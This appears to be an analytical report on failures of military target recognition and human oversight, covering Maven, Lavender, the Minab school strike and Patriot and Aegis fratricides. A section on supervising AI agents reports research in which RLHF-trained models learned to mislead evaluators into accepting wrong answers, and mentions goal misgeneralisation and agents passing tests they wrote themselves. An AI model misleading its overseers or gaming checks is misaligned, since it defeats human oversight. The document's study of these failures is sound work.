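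Camouflage makes a recogniser miss real targets, while decoys make it report false ones. Russia sends cheap foam and wooden decoy drones alongside its armed ones. The decoys carry a lens that makes them look larger to radar. According to media reports cited in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), decoys make up half of the drones launched at Ukraine. A decoy costs less than $10,000, but a Western interceptor missile can cost millions. The decoys work because a radar return is only a proxy for an armed drone, and producing the return can be much cheaper than building the drone. They can fool human radar operators as well as programs.

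Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, wants armies to design deceptions specifically for automated classifiers. He acknowledges that their effect on classifiers is "not an observed result" and that a system trained on known decoys would learn to identify them.

### How well do recognisers work now?

The Air Force, DARPA and Maven figures are at least two years old. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe real progress but give few numbers.

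In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships. By the summer of 2025, Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. On a small boat with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray on the lens could interrupt tracking.

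Putting target recognition on weapons has been harder. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on American drones. Recognition is only part of the problem. Manson also mentions late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to different manufacturers' drones.

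Others report better results in favourable conditions. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told the Air Force Times in 2026 that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose a target and successfully bombed it, although it relied on a map drawn by people. This single success doesn't establish how often the method works.

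CSIS says the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but that assessment measured how few people the platform needs to process targets, not how often its recognisers are right. There appears to be no newer public figure to compare with the 60% from 2024. Recognisers have probably improved since then, but nobody outside the programmes can say by how much, or whether their confidence now falls when their accuracy does.

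### Cummings's argument from self-driving cars

Armed forces rarely publish their failures, so Cummings looked for evidence in a field that has to. American regulators require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, which use neural networks to recognise objects much as some weapons do. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Cummings divides California crashes from 2023 by cause:

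| Type of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for nothing and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
| Bad plan based on a correct view of the road | 7% |

Designers had anticipated only the two smallest categories, and the others emerged on real streets. Cummings concludes that weapons with similar software will have similar hidden faults, that testing only in simulation may never find them, and that governments should build physical test ranges. A false detection would also do more harm in a weapon than in a car, because the car brakes while the weapon might fire.

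The 50% figure is weaker evidence of false detections than it seems. Cummings compares it with about 30% for human drivers, but these are shares of crashes, not rates per mile. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes and are struck from behind in 30 of them. If self-driving cars are struck from behind equally often but have only 30 crashes of other kinds, half of their crashes will be from behind even if they make no false detections. Some of the cars may also have braked for something real, so the category is rightly labeled "possible."

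In San Francisco in 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which braked but hit her. It then lost track of her because she was underneath it, where it had no sensors, and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have remembered that she was there. The car had detected her correctly at first, so a more accurate recogniser would not have been enough to prevent the dragging.

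Cummings also argues that generative AI, which produces text and images, is unfit for weapons, partly because it cannot reliably do mathematics or spatial reasoning. This part of the argument is out of date. Its evidence on spatial reasoning includes tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a best score of 53%. More than six months before the paper appeared, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

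The poor vision of current models is a better argument for caution. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested four leading models on simple visual tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross or saying whether two circles overlap. The models averaged less than 60% accuracy on these tasks, which people find trivial.

Those models are now old, so their scores don't show how well current models perceive images. But the older models had done well on tests of image understanding that look much harder. An army that tests a recogniser only on difficult images could therefore miss a basic weakness.

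The study tested general-purpose models, but Maven doesn't use those to find targets. Manson says that Maven's language models speed up decisions after separate vision software has detected an object. The two kinds of evidence therefore support a narrower claim than Cummings's. General AI is much better at mathematics than Cummings allowed, but that doesn't show that it recognizes objects reliably.

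### Is any of this goal misgeneralisation?

A weapon that attacks the wrong object may have misidentified it, or it may have learned to seek the wrong thing. The standard demonstration of the second problem comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was at the far right-hand end of every training level.

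The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training, getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin in as few as 2% of training levels, the agent made the mistake much less often.

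An agent with the right goal but poor perception would chase things that look like coins, and it would go to the real coin if given its location. An agent that had learned to run to the end would ignore that information.

The same comparison could work for a weapon. Suppose engineers train a drone in simulations where every missile launcher stands on a concrete pad. They then test it with a launcher in a field and an empty pad nearby, and it dives on the pad. If its log shows that it labelled the pad "launcher", it made a recognition error. If the log shows that it correctly labelled the launcher in the field but flew to the pad anyway, it had learned the wrong goal. Some systems steer directly from camera images without producing a label. For those, the engineers would need many more trials, and they might never be entirely sure which of the two errors occurred.

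In the terms used for the port incident, all three military systems failed at the right goal rather than competently pursuing a wrong one. The Air Force algorithm and Maven only produced labels, which became much less accurate in new conditions. The DARPA system did not detect the Marines at all. Maven's recovery after retraining doesn't help classify its failure, because more varied training also fixed the CoinRun agent, which had learned a wrong goal.

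Shortcuts are the closest link between target-recognition errors and misalignment in general AI. A recogniser that has learned "concrete pad" and an agent that has learned "end of the level" both went wrong because two things always appeared together in training and the system learned the wrong one. Maven's sharp drop in performance against green jungle suggests that its algorithms had partly learned the desert background, though the unfamiliar objects could also explain the drop. If a future weapon learns everything from camera input to attack in this way, the same flaw in its training data could give it a wrong goal.

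## Does a human operator catch the machine's errors?

Having a person check the output of target-recognition software helps only if that person notices the software's mistakes in time to correct them. Armed forces usually point to this check when people doubt the software. Maven, for example, only marks possible targets, and a person has to approve each attack. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

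### Why monitoring is harder than doing

Aiming a gun by hand requires a soldier to watch the target and provides practice with every shot, but a soldier supervising an automatic gun may have nothing to do for hours and then have seconds to decide whether the computer is wrong.

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at sustained monitoring. Norman Mackworth, who was studying why British radar operators missed submarines, asked volunteers to watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report each double step. After the first half-hour, they missed noticeably more of them.

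Mackworth's task required only attention. A weapon's supervisor also needs to understand the current situation, including which aircraft are nearby, what the computer has concluded and on what evidence. Someone who has been acting on that information all along already has it, but a supervisor who suddenly has to intervene must first piece it together. Skill is also a problem because, as Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator the hard ones. The operator must then handle difficult situations with little recent practice.

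Hawley encountered these problems on Patriot. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to think that it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

Hawley regards a system with an undertrained crew as fully automatic in effect, because operators who can't tell a false track from a real one will let the computer engage both. American air defences had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the control station.

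Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. This is one specialist's judgement of one weapon, but it rests on long experience and agrees with the laboratory work. It doesn't show how often crews miss errors, because the two shootdowns that prompted the Army to consult him were both cases where crews missed them.

### How often people follow a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that result. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert, and an error of commission by following a wrong instruction.

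In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges during a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that announced when they needed to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed the instruction about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

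Students in a simulator have little at stake, but professional pilots made similar errors in an earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues. The result for omissions is more surprising, because an aid that was usually right made people worse at noticing things they could see without it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military version of the problem on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked participants to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. Participants then saw advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

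People with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on a new system could make them worse supervisors than no course. That is uncertain, because the participants were members of the public answering a survey, who were neither under fire nor under orders to trust the system.

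Expertise doesn't always protect people, either. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested its Autopilot driving software in 2016. He became so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while dealing with emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended use. Weeks later, a driver who was watching a film died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had received repeated warnings from the car to keep both hands on the wheel.

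American regulators examined nearly a thousand Tesla crashes and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. These counts don't show how often drivers miss errors, because they leave out drivers who corrected the car in time. But they do show that automation bias occurs outside laboratories, even among people whose own lives depend on noticing the mistake.

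### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Supervisors of defensive weapons can understandably miss errors, because an incoming missile may be seconds away. People who approve targets from a list usually have more time, but they may not use it to check them.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers described it. The software scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

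The officers said the army approved routine use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding it right about 90% of the time. After that, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and called this role a "stamp of approval".

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it was lawful. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules required an independent examination but officers under pressure spent only seconds on it. But the army didn't say in its reply how long the examinations took, and the officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second check was.

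If the officers' figures are right, the check could have removed few of the errors. Suppose that 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, that reviewers rejected a fraction c of the wrong names, and that they rejected none of the right ones. The share of approved names that were still wrong is then

0.1(1 − c) / (1 − 0.1c).

| Share of wrong names that reviewers catch | Wrong names approved | Share of approved names that are wrong |
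|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,700 | 10% |
| 20% | 2,960 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 370 | 1.1% |

Checking that a target is a man catches an error only when the software has picked out a woman. A man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone would pass. The check was therefore probably near the top of the table. These are numbers of names, not deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

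The army could have checked each name for longer. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,200 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for a team of 30. Ten minutes might still be too little to establish who somebody is, but the army seems to have chosen the short check rather than been forced into it by the number of targets.

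One of Abraham's sources also criticised the training data, which counted civil-defence workers as Hamas operatives. If so, the software may have done what it was trained to do, and the fault would be a specification failure. Reviewers who checked only a target's sex could not have noticed this fault.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives at least 168, a figure from UN and Iranian officials.

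As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its inquiry. President Trump said "I don't think it was us", according to an Associated Press report on the website of Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian deaths from air strikes. American officials have told several news organisations otherwise. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that military investigators had found a targeting mistake, in which Central Command officers attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard had worked out the coordinates from outdated data. The school building had once been part of the base. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which show that a wall between the school and the base appeared at some point from 2013 to 2016, so the data were about ten years old on this point.

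Critics quickly blamed AI, because the United States was using the Maven Smart System on a new scale. Senior officials said the military relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude was built into the system, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports don't establish that the software suggested the school as a target.

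In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign blamed people rather than AI. They said the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that Central Command had built over decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Much of their account is inferred from how the military normally works, but it fits the investigators' reported finding about outdated data.

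Several checks could have caught the mistake:

| Check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| An analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike | Others missed the note, and the military's data systems did not share information |
| Central Command and its lawyers reviewed the target list | The site stayed on the list |
| Reviewers looked at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours | Without older images for comparison, they had little reason to doubt the record |
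| Software could have compared old and new satellite images | It is unclear whether anybody asked for this |
| The targeting platform could have flagged old data | It is unclear whether anybody had set it up to do so |

The first row comes from a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, and the next three come from Albergotti. The last comes from the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The institute argues that such platforms can flag old data and prompt users to verify it, so if the system did use outdated data, that was a preventable failure in how people configured it.

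On this evidence, the people in the loop failed to correct a wrong record, and the machine may not have made an error for them to catch. O'Connor mentions reports that "over-reliance on AI" contributed, which could still be true if software turned old entries into strike plans faster than reviewers could question them. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many reviewers worked in parallel on a list that existed long before the war. In the terms used for the port incident, Minab combined a faulty input with an oversight failure, and nothing published so far suggests misalignment.

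Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. He has a fair point about what software can do, but the military apparently already had a capable language model in its targeting system, and somebody still had to ask it to look for schools. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

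### What Airwars found in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether software makes human decisions better or worse on average. In November 2026 Airwars tried a broader comparison in Somalia, where the American military began using Maven in December 2017. The results appear in Shabibi (2026), *Maven's dawn*, and in an article Airwars produced with The Intercept, which Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises.

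| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to U.S. forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the other 19 deaths came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to about 32 in 153. With numbers this small, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in four if the true rate had not changed.

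It is also unclear whether Maven caused the rise in strikes. Shortly before it arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The military no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes. These changes would probably increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, with or without AI. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still secret.

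The death toll also depends on which reports one accepts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The two minimums in the comparison already add up to 104 in four years, so the comparison probably uses a broader or more recent count. By February 2020, the US military's Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of attacks, according to The Intercept (2020).

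The data therefore support Airwars's more modest conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but they don't show that Maven increased it. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but only the military has the records for that. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. The military recognised only two casualties, so it could not have learned much from checking its own figures.

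A strike in Syria shows how accurate software could still lead to more civilian deaths. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said the people inside were farm workers on their way home. The attack killed two of them and blew off Barakat's right arm. Shabibi writes that the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a person wrongly judged it hostile. When software finds more objects, people have more of these judgements to make, so they can make more mistakes even if they judge each object as well as before.

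The military has seldom said which strikes used Maven. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It is unclear whether Maven contributed to his death.

### When people overrule the machine

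Accident records make operators look worse than they are, because an attack that somebody prevents leaves no wreckage and often leads to no inquiry. The most famous known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and reported it as one, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches. In 2003, officers at a Patriot battery checked a track's flight data and did not fire on the second F/A-18.

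In both cases people had independent reasons to doubt the computer's conclusion. Petrov knew what an American attack ought to look like, and the Patriot officers could see that a supposed missile was not flying like one. The reviewers of the Minab target had only the outdated record, so reading it more carefully might not have helped.

Distrust of a machine can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes accident as a case of bias against automation, because the crew's belief contradicted the altitude Aegis had recorded. After the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the U.S. Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says there was often too little time to get permission to engage a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. He calls it lucky that no more missiles came.

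How cautious a crew should be depends on how many people each kind of mistake would kill. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did, and a mistaken shot kills two, as the one that hit the Tornado did. If p is the probability that a track is a real missile, holding fire leads to 28p deaths on average and firing leads to 2(1 − p). Firing leads to fewer deaths whenever p is above 2/30, or about 7%, so a crew could be right to fire at tracks that usually aren't missiles.

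The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Most missiles don't hit a barracks, and if the average one would kill a single person, p has to exceed two-thirds. The calculation also assumes that interceptors always work and that the crew must decide immediately. Often the best choice is to spend a few more seconds checking the track, if the crew has something to check it against.

### People supervising AI agents

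An AI agent is a general-purpose model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and changing files. Much like a Patriot crew, its users can choose to approve each action in advance or let the agent continue unless they interrupt.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are presumably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it also doesn't show whether they caught the harmful ones. If two requests in every hundred would do damage, a user who refuses seven might have refused both of those or neither.

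As users of an AI agent gain experience, they move from approving each action to supervising the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when the agent needs correcting, which would be better than approving every step by reflex. This is hard to confirm because interruptions reveal only the problems that users noticed.

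*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with 248 people by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, provides more direct evidence. Participants used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit-card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how far participants could intervene at each stage. Involving people in the execution helped when the plan was good, but participants too easily trusted plans that looked plausible. This resembles the errors of commission in the flight simulator, but time pressure cannot explain it here.

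Experience with a good system may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated car carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable ones. Similarly, someone who has watched an agent write excellent code might trust it too much with a legal contract.

An agent's errors can be harder to recognize than a weapon's. The Patriot crews would have known that a Tornado was friendly if they had been able to see it, but a person who reads every line of an agent's program may still not know whether it works. Wen and colleagues studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF is training that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted wrong answers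 more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

Those models are old, and evaluators with more time might have done better. Still, no weapon discussed so far was trained on its operators' approval, so none had training that could make its mistakes more convincing to them. A Patriot's false missile track looked real by accident. With general AI, training on a supervisor's ratings can help produce errors that the supervisor won't notice.

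The other difference favours the supervisors of general AI, who can often take their time and undo mistakes. A programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but an operator cannot call back an interceptor that has hit an aircraft. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface looked irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would still take about eight that look irreversible.

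Extra time helps only if people are willing to doubt the machine. The British Post Office had years to investigate its faulty accounting software, which was not AI. Kahn and colleagues recount that the software's errors led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were stealing than that the software was wrong.

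Time also helps more when the reviewer has evidence that the agent did not supply. If an agent writes both a program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task can affect both, and the program will pass. A programmer who sees that result is in much the same position as the command centre that took two Patriot batteries' agreement as confirmation. Tests that someone else wrote before the agent began would be a better check, because they don't depend on the agent's understanding of the task.

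## Why were known faults left in place, and which repairs worked?

People had noticed most of the faults behind these accidents before the faults did any harm. An RCA engineer complained about the Aegis altitude display more than ten years before the Vincennes shot down an airliner. The Army knew about Patriot's clock error two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed badly in many exercises before 2003, and the Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks before the ship's accident. The most specific warning, about Patriot's automatic mode, came eleven years before that mode contributed to Nathan White's death.

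### The warning of 1992

After the Gulf War, Hawley worked at Fort Bliss on a project about automation in air-defence command posts. He had read the research on how people supervise automated machines and concluded that the Army would have trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He raised this with the people who developed the system and its training, but without success. To focus the discussions, he wrote a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, which he did not publish at the time. The project ended late in 1992, and he moved on to other work.

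The Army then used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training. Hawley says later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incidents as the 2003 war, and that the Army did not act on those either. In 2004 he gave his old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

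The story comes from Hawley, and people remember the warnings that came true better than the ones that didn't. An army can't act on every warning it receives, but this one was about a specific mode of one weapon, and using that mode more cautiously would have required no new hardware. Hawley blames the Army's inaction on its success in the Gulf War, where the lack of shootdowns looked like evidence that the automatic mode was safe.

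### Were the accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some technologies will have accidents whatever their operators do. *Machine Failing* summarises his theory, which concerns systems that are both complex, so that many parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Tight coupling requires a central authority that can act at once, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment, and no organisation can fully meet both requirements. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system. In 1979, for example, American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after data from a training tape entered the system while a circuit in a ground station briefly failed.

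The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. A mistaken track, the agreement of two batteries, launchers on standby and an order that only meant "get ready" combined within seconds. The standby rule was a safeguard. If Perrow was right, safeguards should sometimes cause accidents, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

The Tornado shootdown was much less of a coincidence than a list of its five causes suggests. Three of them, the broad missile criteria, the missing IFF codes and the poor communications, affected every aircraft that passed that battery, and the Army could have corrected them at any time. Only the dead transponder and the steep approach had to coincide. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition that varies between flights is present independently on one flight in ten. Five such conditions would coincide on one flight in 100,000, but two would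 coincide on one flight in 100.

Perrow's theory fits the Dhahran failure worst. The battery failed because of one arithmetic error that grew at a known rate and disappeared whenever somebody restarted the computer. The theory doesn't explain why nobody told the crew when to restart it.

### Can some organisations avoid accidents?

A rival school, known as high-reliability theory, studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, including the U.S. Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. It argues that these organisations defer to experienced operators, learn from their failures, and shift authority between headquarters and the people on the spot as the situation requires.

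By that standard, the Army handled Patriot poorly. It used less experienced crews, learned little from the close calls of 1991, and taught operators to trust the computer. High-reliability theory therefore explains better than Perrow's theory why a known problem lasted eleven years. But it is hard to test, because scholars tend to identify reliable organisations by their good safety records. If one of these organisations later has an accident, they can conclude that it was never that reliable.

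Comparing two organisations that use similar technology is a fairer test. Kahn and colleagues compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They described the Army's practice as biased "towards the system" and the Navy's as biased "towards the human", and concluded that training, doctrine and certification can lead two forces to use the same kind of tool very differently.

The brief appeared in November 2024. On 22 December, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two friendly aircraft, as many friendly aircraft as the Patriots had engaged in the whole 2003 war. The Navy's investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on technology, a habit the comparison had associated with the Army.

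The Gettysburg accident suggests that good practice depends on how well a particular crew has prepared, and that a service can't rely on its reputation. It doesn't refute the comparison, because Kahn and colleagues had allowed that mishaps remain possible, especially under stress, and the Gettysburg had hardly trained with its strike group. The Vincennes accident also weakens the Navy's side of the comparison, because a bias towards human judgment led the crew to trust a mistaken belief over accurate data. There have been too few accidents to say which service's approach kills fewer people.

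### Did the faults come from the way the military buys software?

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote *Machine Failing*, thinks both theories start too late, after the military has put its software into use. He blames the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which officials write the requirements, then contractors design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators first try it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

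Ding expects three results: confusing displays and controls, weaknesses that nobody discovers in time, and known problems that nobody fixes. An early Patriot interface was both confusing and left unfixed. Hawley's tests with users showed that it was prone to errors, and he recalled that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding also cites a study of military aviation accidents, which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage.

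This explanation fits the Vincennes, whose altitude display resulted from choices made in the 1970s. It also fits the destroyer John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Ding goes too far, though, in arguing that a better Army culture could not have prevented the Dhahran failure. Even with the old software, an order to restart the computer every eight hours would have protected the barracks, because the clock error took much longer than that to become dangerous. Likewise, the crew that shot down the Tornado could have entered narrower missile criteria by hand if headquarters had told them to. Contractors and procurement officials may have built these faults in, but the Army still had simple ways to manage them.

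Finding an early design decision behind a software accident doesn't prove that the waterfall method was to blame, because almost any such accident has one in its history. Comparing waterfall systems with ones that operators helped to shape throughout would be more convincing. Ding describes one system of the second kind, the software that Kessel Run, an Air Force unit, supplied for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers revised it repeatedly with feedback from users, and Ding argues that this reduced the risks. The case is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about weapons, because airlift software doesn't have to distinguish a friendly jet from a missile.

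### What the repairs achieved and cost

The British board's proposal to narrow Patriot's missile criteria would probably have saved the Tornado. It would also have made Patriot more likely to miss a real missile of a type that planners did not expect Iraq to have, so the repair depends on accurate intelligence. Narrower criteria would not have saved White, whose aircraft appeared on the screen as a ballistic missile, not an anti-radiation missile.

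Giving operators more control had mixed results. The improvised version, which kept launchers on standby, contributed to the second shootdown. After the war, the Army added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system isn't always right. But when he wrote in 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, which he still considered too short for such a complex job.

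It is hard to know how well these changes worked, because Patriot engagements are rare. In 2003, two engagements in 11 were against friendly aircraft. If nothing had improved and the conditions stayed the same, the chance that the next n engagements would include no friendly aircraft is

(9/11)ⁿ.

If the repairs had made no difference, the chance of every engagement being correct would be 37% for five engagements, 13% for ten and 5% for fifteen. The Army would therefore need about fifteen correct engagements in a row to be reasonably confident that the repairs had made a difference, which is more engagements than it had in the whole war.

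In 2003 the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire, and Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war. In that sense, this was the only repair that year that certainly worked. But it left little defence against ballistic missiles, and if Iraq had fired more of them, there could have been another strike like the one at Dhahran. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

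The Navy responded to the Gettysburg shootdown with software fixes and retraining. These address the two main findings, faulty identification (IFF) equipment and a poorly prepared crew, but there appear to be no public figures on how well they have worked. Even a repaired IFF set will sometimes fail. The crew's most dangerous mistake was believing that a broken set was working, so a clear on-screen warning that the set is down would be the more valuable fix.

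### Review before deployment

The Pentagon already has a rule about such warnings. Its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to "provide transparent feedback on system status". The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, almost two years before the Gettysburg shootdown. But the ship's equipment was much older, and a rule for designing new weapons does little to improve equipment already installed on ships.

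The directive's main safeguard is senior review. Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs one review before formal development and another before fielding (Breaking Defense, 2023). Laboratory work and field experiments don't need a review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive either review for "urgent military need". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that the 2012 version required the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries to certify that a weapon met 11 requirements beyond the usual legal and safety standards.

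While in use, a weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. The Congressional Research Service notes that if the system changes, for instance by learning from new data, it must be tested again.

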